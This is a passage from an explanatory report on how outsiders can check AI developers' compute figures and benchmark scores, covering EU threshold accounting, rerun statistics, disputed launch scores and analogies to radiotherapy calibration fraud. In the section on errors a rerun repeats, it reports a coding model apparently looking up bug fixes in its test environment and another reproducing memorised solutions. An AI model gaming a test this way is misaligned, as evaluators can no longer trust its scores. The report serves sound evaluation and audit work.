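Near the threshold, the method used to combine two estimates can determine whether the result exceeds it. Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. For estimates of 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24, just below the threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, just above it.

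This imprecision hardly matters for judging risk, because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a 30% difference is about two months of growth in training runs at recent rates. But it matters legally, because the developer's duties change at the threshold. A developer that wants to stay below it can pick the most favourable assumption at every step and still believe its estimate is within the margin.

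### Disagreements about what to count

Two careful people can also get very different totals because they disagree about which computation to count. The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer rejects. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out the compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, so it might be able to lower its total by publishing the data.

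The Commission also leaves out exploratory research, tests of the finished model, and operations that chips repeat to save memory. For models below the systemic-risk threshold, it uses a narrower definition, counting only compute that directly updates the parameters. One model can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that narrow rules invite developers to move work into exempt categories. They would count nearly everything a developer spends on a project, including failed experiments and discarded versions. They object that guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, leaves out discarded versions and repeated operations. Erben and colleagues largely follow the industry's approach, reasoning that discarded versions, like earlier research, advance the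 field in general rather than any particular model.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments before the final run | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count | Leave out if reusable | Count |
| Training a larger "teacher" model whose answers the new model learns from | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
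| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | Count | Count | May leave out |
| Another developer's open model, used as the starting point | Count | Count | Leave out |

Casper and colleagues' total is not always the highest, because they exempt some compute. They exempt work that only reduces risks to society, to avoid discouraging it, but the developer would have to justify each exemption. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training can also make a model more capable. Casper and colleagues also exempt the compute used to produce open models and data that a developer gets free from others, partly because the amount may be unknown. To prevent abuse, they suggest still counting models and data that the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months.

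The rule for counting the compute of combined models can change the total tenfold. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. They would count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25 FLOP, although they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer would add up the compute of all ten, giving 10^26 FLOP.

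Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example of narrow counting. It learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, but its reported cost of less than $6 million excludes training the R1 model. Casper and colleagues conclude that the real cost was much greater. DeepSeek disclosed some of what was left out, stating in its report that the figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments.

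The teacher alone may not have added much compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went into training after the main run. The version of R1 that DeepSeek later released was built on DeepSeek-V3's base model, so the total already includes most of its compute. If the teacher was similar, it would add about a quarter to that total, bringing it to roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

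Experiments could add far more compute. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The MiniMax figure falls to about 12% without a group of video models, one of which accounts for much of the estimated training cost.

DeepSeek has not published such a breakdown for DeepSeek-V3. If its final run also made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of its research computing, the total would be between 1.5 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold. This estimate is probably too high, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run, so the same money buys fewer operations. A company's research also serves more than one model. Still, the choice of rule could change the total severalfold, whereas the Commission's margin for estimation errors is 30%.

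A checker therefore needs to know which rule the developer used. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that lists each activity, how the developer estimated its compute and why it left anything out. With this, a checker could recalculate the total under another rule. Casper and colleagues also propose a separate cost threshold, because a developer that buys synthetic data from another company may not know how much compute was used to make it but will have the invoice.

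### When the inputs are missing

Most leading developers do not publish enough for either method. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. In March 2026, Denain and Wu found that companies still rarely disclosed this division. They could study MiniMax and Z.ai only because both had published their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange that January. Denain and Wu hoped for similar disclosures if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX also went public.

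The AI Office can ask a developer for its compute figures, but the developer does not have to publish them. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. To apply that test, the company needs a figure that the original developer may not have published.

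Outsiders have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Epoch AI uses a developer's own total if there is one, and otherwise tries the two standard methods. Its margins of error depend on how much it had to guess. An estimate that lacks only the utilisation usually counts as "confident", meaning within a factor of three. For one medical language model, Epoch AI knew the chip and the training time but not the number format, which could change the result fourfold, so it rated the estimate "likely", meaning within a factor of ten. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is "speculative" because the chips and the training time come from second-hand reports.

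These labels reflect how much information is missing, not whether the developer was honest. Epoch AI also rates a figure as "confident" if the developer reported it directly, so a false report could receive the best rating.

Another approach is to estimate how much computing power a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated the computing capacity of five leading developers, including OpenAI. Multiplying a company's capacity by the length of a training run gives an upper limit on the run's compute. The real figure may be far lower, because the company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

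If almost nothing is known about a model's design or the chips used to train it, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's scores, using several benchmarks where possible. This works best if the new model was trained about as efficiently as the others. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs can score well with little training of its own, so the method would overestimate its compute. Any error in the benchmark scores also carries over into the estimate, and developers report many of those scores themselves.

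## Rerunning a benchmark

Outsiders can often check a benchmark score more directly than a compute figure. Nobody would repeat a training run of 10^25 FLOP to check a number, but anyone with access to a released model can give it the same questions and mark the answers, without needing the developer's records of the original ones. In that respect, a rerun is more like an audit with detectors sent by post than a second dose calculation.

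### What a faithful rerun needs

A rerun is faithful if the checker matches the developer's model version, questions, scaffold, sampling budget and grading. The sampling budget is the amount of work the model may do on each question, including how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. Public access usually provides only part of what the checker needs.

| Condition | Available to an outsider | Only from the developer or the benchmark's owner |
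|---|---|---|
| Model version | Released versions, often with a date in the name | Internal, pre-release and withdrawn versions |
| Questions | Public test sets | Private and internal test sets, and a list of any questions the developer skipped |
| Scaffold | Open-source scaffolds and published prompts | Internal scaffolds and undisclosed prompts |
| Sampling budget | The reasoning levels on sale | Higher internal levels, and the number of attempts behind the score |
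| Grading | Published answers and test programs | Private answers and internal grading software |

Even a simple test can be run in different ways. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each, so the checker has little to decide except the prompt and a few settings. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running it and found that each used a different prompt. The programs' default temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one OpenAI model, gpt-oss, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores varied similarly with the settings fixed.

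The scaffold matters far more when the model has to use tools. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs, and the model must write fixes that pass a set of tests. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The developer and the checker can also run different sets of questions. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of technical issues. A model that solves 334 of 477 scores 70%. If it would have failed the other 23, a checker who ran all 500 would get 67%.

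Strict grading can also lower a score. Epoch AI gives no marks on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format, and one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

For an open model, the checker also has to choose a provider to run it. Epoch AI tested the Chinese model GLM-4.6 through 15 providers, and its scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from about 80% to below 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing, and Epoch AI counted these failures as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do. A checker who got 40% might blame the developer for a fault at the provider.

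To avoid this, checkers often try different providers until they can reproduce a known score. But if that score is the one they are meant to check, the match proves little, as when the Edinburgh staff altered RadCalc's input until its result matched theirs. Epoch AI used a better method for DeepSeek-V3.2, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It first used public benchmarks to confirm that the model did equally well at an outside provider and on DeepSeek's own service, then ran the private test at the outside provider.

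### How close two runs should be

Two faithful runs will rarely give identical scores, so the checker needs a tolerance, much like a physicist's action level. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. If every answer is simply right or wrong, a score of p on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 80% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far, to 5.6 points on either side of the score.

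Those 2.8 points combine uncertainty from two sources. The benchmark's writers could have chosen other questions of the same kind, which might have suited the model better or worse. The model may also get a question right in one run and wrong in the next, because it picks its words partly at random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

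A rerun uses the same 198 questions, so any luck in choosing them affects both scores equally, and only variation between runs can make the scores differ. A model that always gave the same answers would get the same score twice, even if the questions suited it unusually well. The 2.8 points are therefore an upper limit on the standard deviation between single runs, reached only if the model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly.

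Real models answer some questions more consistently than others. Suppose a model always gets 70% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20%. Its average score is 80%, and only its results on that remaining 20% vary from run to run. The score on each of those questions has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so with 198 questions in total, the standard deviation between runs is √(0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 198) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

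The developer's score and the checker's both vary between runs, so the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances. Averaging a score over several runs divides its variance by the number of runs. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, that the checker should tolerate so that 95% of honestly reported scores pass.

| Developer's runs | Checker's runs | Tolerance in the example above | Tolerance if every question has an 80% chance |
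|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 16 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

A checker can work out where a model falls between the last two columns by running the test many times and noting which answers change. The developer has to supply the number of runs behind the reported score.

One honestly reported score in 20 will still fail, so a checker who reruns the tests behind 100 such scores should expect about five false alarms. A developer could also add two points to every score and pass most individual comparisons. The bias would show up only in the average over many scores.

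Setting the temperature to 0 makes runs more alike, but Miller advises against it because it changes how the model behaves. In one of Miller's examples, which uses true-or-false questions, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. If the developer had tested that model at a normal temperature, a checker who used 0 would find an eight-point gap even though neither had made a mistake.

### How well reported scores hold up

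Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the scores reported for eight models from 2024 and 2025, each from a different developer.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
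| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant. The test was probably too lenient, because its standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points included uncertainty from the choice of questions, even though both scores came from the same questions. OpenAI could have reported 88% for GPT-5 and still passed. But the real gaps would also pass a stricter test, since even the largest is within the 3.2 points calculated above for comparing a single run with an average of 16 runs.

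Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap was 1.1 points. This could easily be chance, since seven coin tosses split at least 6 to 1 one time in eight.

The comparison included only one model from each developer, so it left out an older mismatch. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that different settings caused the gap but could not identify them, because published scores often omit the prompt and temperature.

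Checkers who can download a model control nearly everything about the test, yet they sometimes get scores far from the published ones. *dQwen3.5* (2026) reran published tests of several open models to check its own testing software. Over 18 comparisons, the median difference was about two points, but two coding scores differed by about 13. Dream-7B scored 44.5% on the coding test HumanEval instead of the published 57.9%, because its developers' test program generated or processed the answers differently. The paper used one setting for every model, which made the comparison consistent but also lowered the score of a rival to the model it was presenting. A checker's choice of settings can therefore serve the checker's interests as well.

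Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, made a larger comparison in *Close, But How Close?* (March 2026), matching 194 scores that developers had reported with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), a bias that did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. Random variation between runs would largely cancel out over this many pairs, so the bias must have another cause.

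That cause need not be dishonesty. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that software compared the test methods where it had the details, and a language model judged the rest. Some pairs may therefore involve different scaffolds or budgets, and developers have an incentive to use the ones that suit their model. A minority of large gaps probably accounts for much of the average, since the page presents a pair that differs by 0.2 points as typical. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides to compare.

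Most scores never get such a check. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they launched models in 2025. Only one developer highlighted a score for 63.2% of them. GPQA Diamond is one of the few in wide use, so it may be a poor guide to the rest. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open models, found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. In 22, the developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed.

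### Two older disputes: o3 and o1

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when the next-best model scored about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, then tested the model and got about 10%, as BusinessGhana reported.

Chance cannot explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290, so the uncertainty from the choice of questions matters here. The standard error is 3.2 points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for a score of 10% on 290. The standard error of the difference is therefore 3.7 points, and the gap is about four times that.

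Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold or let the model compute for longer, or the newer set might have been harder. At the announcement, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the result needed "aggressive test-time compute settings".

ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products. It also said every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, confirmed that the company had optimised the public version for speed and everyday use.

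OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. The rerun therefore showed that customers would not get 25% in an ordinary test of the model they could buy, but too many of the conditions had changed for it to show whether OpenAI's original run had scored 25%.

The dispute over an earlier model, o1, was mainly about the scaffold. OpenAI had reported 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but in early 2025 the researcher Alejandro Cuadron measured 30%, according to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*. OpenAI had used Agentless, a scaffold that gives the model very specific instructions. Cuadron used OpenHands, which gives the model more freedom to choose its approach, and said experts had considered OpenHands the best option when OpenAI ran its tests.

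Cuadron suspected that Agentless favoured models that had memorised solutions. But o1 may instead have been bad at planning its own work, in which case OpenAI's and Cuadron's results were both correct but measured different things. The rerun could not show which explanation was right because it changed the scaffold. It would have needed Agentless to check OpenAI's figure and new problems to test for memorisation.

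### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

The scaffold can still change the score of a much stronger model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and highlighted its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the model must work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds. The standard scaffold, which is the same for every developer's model, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The "provider adapter" also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

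| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize ran all of these tests itself and now publishes clearly labelled results for both scaffolds. The standard scaffold allows a fair comparison between developers, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that many outlets, including Constantin's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard scaffold. Astra's best score on the standard scaffold was 62.7%, which reduces its lead over Sol from 92 points to 55.

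OpenAI also changed several other figures in its launch announcement within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Fable 5.1 in the table is a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

| Figure | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination (false statement) rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
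| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, internal cybersecurity test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Only some of the changes favored Astra. Two Anthropic models, for example, gained between one and two points on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the figures would represent its best estimate of how the available models perform.

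For FrontierMath, random variation could account for changes of this size. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 43 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and two of them are public. The percentages in OpenAI's announcement all match whole numbers of correct answers out of the remaining 41. Fable 5.1's score fell from 36 correct answers to 32 and then rose to 34. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the standard error is about 6 points. But OpenAI usually takes its rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so the score may instead have changed because OpenAI switched sources.

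The changes in the hallucination rates are harder to attribute to chance. Both models' rates fell by between two and three points at the same time and then returned exactly to their starting values, which suggests that OpenAI changed the test or its grading and then changed it back. Outsiders cannot check this by rerunning the test, because it is internal. Forlini quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who point out that Astra's system card does not give the number of questions. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a standard error.

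OpenAI was considering changing Sol's cybersecurity score from 11.5% back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. An outsider who reran the benchmark with ordinary access would probably have got about half the published score and had no way of knowing why.

Before the launch, OpenAI sent journalists a draft that gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, the result for maximum effort with the adapter. The later figure of 99.9% is the result for high effort. OpenAI stated in the announcement that scores were the maximum at any effort level. But the highest of six results tends to be partly luck, so a checker who repeats only that run should expect a slightly lower score.

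Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and the test set-up are still changing. Chen wants companies to state what has changed whenever they revise a score. Outsiders could then tell a corrected mistake from a new run under different conditions.

### Errors that a rerun repeats

A rerun that copies all the developer's conditions also copies any faults in the questions and grading, so the shared fraction for these faults in the shared-error formula is 100%.

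SWE-bench Verified turned out to have serious faults of both kinds. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each problem in an older benchmark and removing the flawed ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for instance, accept a fix only if it contains a function whose name the problem description never mentions.

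Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%, however good it was at programming, and any number of outside checkers would get the same score.

The leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. The bugs come from public software projects, so AI developers can easily include the fixes in their training data by accident. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce an original fix or specific details of a problem's wording. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

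If GPT-5.2 produced all 31 solutions only because of leaked material, the leak added about six points to its score, and a faithful rerun would have reproduced that increase. Leaks and faulty tests may even offset each other, leaving a score that looks believable despite both errors.

The test environment can also reveal answers. The coding model IQuest-Coder outscored much larger models on SWE-bench, but its environment apparently contained the software's complete history, including later versions with the bugs already fixed. The Decoder reports that the model looked up the solutions there. A checker who used the same environment would have confirmed the score.

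Private questions help against leaks but can still contain errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, because 42% of the problems in the benchmark had errors. Its independent test of o3 a year earlier had used the uncorrected version. Grading software also makes mistakes. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark where the correct answer was "$5" and the software rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". After researchers revised the faulty benchmarks in one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to near the top.

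To detect a leak, a checker can test the model on new questions of the same kind and see whether its score falls. The uncertainty from the choice of questions then matters again. With 198 old and 198 new questions and a score near 80%, the tolerance is about eight points, too wide to reliably detect a leak that raised the score by six points. Narrowing the tolerance to six points would take about 340 questions in each set, and even then the checker would miss such a leak about half the time because of random variation.

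In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on questions their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This guards against leaks, but other outsiders cannot repeat the tests while the questions stay secret.

### What public access cannot test

Even a perfect match confirms a score only for the version that the checker tested. In April 2025, Meta admitted that it had promoted scores from a different version of Llama 4 than the one it released, according to BusinessGhana. The company denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that it had "fudged" them, Forlini reports. Epoch AI's comparison had nevertheless supported the GPQA Diamond score for Llama 4 Maverick, so one successful rerun doesn't guarantee that a developer's other scores are reliable.

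Safety tests are particularly hard for outsiders to repeat. A developer may report that its model scored low on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. The public version will normally refuse such requests, so an outsider who runs the test will also get a low score, even if the model has the relevant knowledge. To measure what the model could do if someone got round its safeguards, the checker needs a version without them, and only the developer can supply one if the model is closed.

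The questions may have to stay private too, because detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker. But a checker who sends private questions to a closed model also sends them to its developer. Epoch AI notes that developers' own services often protect data less well than outside providers do, so evaluators may prefer to avoid those services for private tests, which is possible only with open models. Sometimes a developer already has some of the questions. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

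A safety test also needs a scaffold and a reasoning level that bring out the model's full ability. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on those two choices. A developer that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could choose a weak set-up and report the result accurately. A checker who repeated the test with the same set-up would then confirm the score.

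## When the developer keeps the records

A developer that chooses a weak test set-up can mislead a checker without reporting a single false number. It could also report false ones. The main objection to using the second dose check as a model for AI runs as follows:

1. A recalculation shows only that a figure follows from its inputs.
2. The inputs come from the developer's raw logs, the original machine records of a training run or test.
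3. The developer can alter, select or omit logs without leaving a trace.
4. The developer may gain by doing so.

If all four premises hold, recalculation protects an outsider against the developer's mistakes but not against deception.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines four levels of assurance. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks testing a model and largely trust what the company tells them. At level 2, they spend months and also see samples of the logs and records of how the company divided its compute. At either level, auditors can find honest errors but are less likely to find fraud, and they cannot detect a training run the company has not disclosed. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to deal with deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was feasible yet, but that level 3 might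 be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Recalculation does catch careless lies, because invented numbers may not fit together, but a competent liar would choose numbers that do.

An outside checker can verify the benchmark scores of a released model without the developer's records by rerunning the test. For training compute and for tests of unreleased models, the checker largely depends on what the developer provides.

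### What outsiders can see

A checker can count a model's parameters from its published weights, but the architecture-based estimate also needs the number of training tokens, which can't be determined from the weights.

For a large company, the upper limit that chip purchases put on compute is too high to be much use. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's higher threshold, in about two weeks. A company that owns that many could exceed the threshold many times a year, and nobody could tell from its purchases whether it had.

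Electricity is more informative, because a utility normally meters it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the draw of an H100 at about 1 kilowatt including its share of the server, or 1.6 with cooling. A run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes 7 million chip-hours and uses about 11 gigawatt-hours. A checker who knew only the electricity use would have to allow for utilisation between 20% and 60%, which gives a range of 5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The checker could catch a developer that reported a tenth of its compute, but not one that reported 9.4 × 10^24 instead of 1.1 × 10^25. The checker would also need to know how much of the electricity went to other work.

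The pattern of power use can show what kind of work the chips are doing. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate at once and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method to detect that cycle with a meter outside the operator's control. They tested it on simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be only answering users' requests. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

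They also tried eight ways of hiding the beat, and only one defeated the method. An operator who drastically varied the amount of work in each step could hide training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model this way.

These results come from a mathematical model of power use, not from a real data centre. The method would also flag other work with a similar pattern of power use. More importantly for checking a compute figure, it detects training but doesn't show which model is being trained or how many operations the training takes. A leading developer openly trains models much of the time, so detecting training in its data centre would not help verify its figure.

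### Records that have to agree

Altering the logs of a large training run can leave traces in other records, so the claim that a developer can do it "without leaving a trace" is too strong. The software that assigns chips to jobs records those assignments, storage systems hold saved versions of the model, engineers discuss breakdowns in messages, and a cloud company may have issued invoices. A developer that used 60,000 chips and reported 50,000 would have to make all these records match the lower figure, without knowing which ones a checker would ask to see.

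How much protection this gives depends on who holds the records. A developer can take its time rewriting files on its own servers, using a program that keeps them consistent, but it does not control the records of a utility or a cloud company. A developer that owns its data centres leaves fewer records with other companies than one that rents them.

Leaving a whole run out of the records is also easier than altering its entry. The remaining records can all be authentic and agree with one another. An auditor who samples the listed runs at random will never draw the missing one, however large the sample.

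### Staff and penalties

A developer's staff may report a deception that outsiders cannot see, though Yann LeCun's account of Meta's Llama 4 results confirmed a problem that was already public. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that the results were "fudged" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The use of different models had come out almost immediately after Llama 4's release.

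Someone who knows about a false figure may keep quiet because they own shares in the company or fear losing their job. Falsifying an entry in a compute report might also take only two or three people, many fewer than a secret data centre needs. A lack of complaints is therefore only weak evidence that the company reported its figures honestly. Brundage and colleagues propose bounties for whistleblowers who disclose unaccounted-for compute, but only as part of a level 4 audit.

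Penalties give a developer a reason to be honest if it thinks someone might find out. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational actor cheats only if

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Suppose a false compute figure is worth €100 million to a developer. A €1 million penalty would deter the developer only if the chance of being caught were at least 99%. If the penalty were €1.2 billion, an 8% chance would be enough.

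The lower penalty is about the size of the largest fine for one violation of California's SB 53, which is $1 million. That law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and may not cover a compute figure. The EU's AI Act allows the higher penalty, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for violations that include giving the Commission incorrect information. A company would need a turnover of at least €40 billion to face a fine that large. Lost customers and lawsuits could add to the cost in either place.

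Even a very large fine deters little if the chance of detection is close to zero, and recalculating a figure from the developer's own inputs barely raises that chance. Regulators would also have to show that a wrong figure was not an honest estimate, which would be hard near a threshold, where the Commission accepts an error of 30%.

### Ten false calibration documents

Hospitals also keep their own records, and at least one hospital physicist falsified them. If a second check is still worth doing in radiotherapy, it might seem worth doing for AI figures too, even though developers control their logs.

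*Accident prevention through calibration of radiotherapy equipment*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the case without naming the Ohio hospital, but the details match the graph-paper error at Riverside Methodist Hospital in Columbus. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) names the hospital in *Bulletin 76-08* (1976) and attributes the wrong doses there to human error in calculating the machine's output. An entry in the NRC's document index records that a patient treated there died in December 1975 from an excessive dose, after staff used wrong data to calculate the exposure time.

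The hospital had calibrated its cobalt unit correctly at first. From 1974 to 1976, the physicist read the output off the graph instead of measuring it regularly. Because of the switch to ordinary paper, the line fell too fast and the horizontal scale no longer matched the calendar. The error grew almost steadily, and 426 patients received significant overdoses, which the IAEA puts at 10% to 55%. The IAEA also says that the physicist underestimated the dose rate by up to 45%, but that would cause an overdose of 82%, so the two ranges are not quite consistent.

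The accident was discovered when patients showed symptoms of overexposure. During the investigation, the physicist produced ten falsified calibration documents that showed the correct output, although nobody had checked it for 22 months.

An auditor who had only those false documents would have concluded that the hospital calibrated its machine regularly. But the cobalt source was still there, and anyone with a detector could measure it. Cobalt-60 loses half its strength every 5.3 years, so a physicist could also use one good measurement to calculate what the machine had been delivering in the past. Twenty-two months before that measurement, the source would have been about 27% stronger.

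The NRC responded in August 1976 by asking every hospital it licensed to use such a unit to measure the output again and compare it with the calculated value. If the two values differed by more than 5%, the hospital had to do a full calibration. Hospitals still made these measurements themselves, so a dishonest physicist could have falsified the new results too. A hospital could instead send in recent results from an outside measurement programme, such as the one that later became part of IROC. The NRC also warned that it might require some hospitals to join a programme of its own.

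Remeasuring also finds honest mistakes. In Costa Rica in 1996, a physicist calibrating a new cobalt source read 0.3 minutes as 30 seconds instead of 18, which made treatment times 66% too long. An oncologist from another hospital noticed unusually severe reactions in patients treated with the source. A different physicist then cross-checked the dose rate and found the error, which had affected 115 patients, according to the IAEA.

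### Why a training run is different

No detector can measure a training run after it has finished. The model's weights do not record how many operations produced them, and nothing about them changes at a known rate, as the activity of a cobalt source does.

The checker could in principle repeat the training run, given the developer's data and code. At DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million and one of 10^26 about $170 million. Even a successful repeat would show only that the declared run can produce a similar model. The developer could still have done other work that it didn't declare.

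| | Hospital | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
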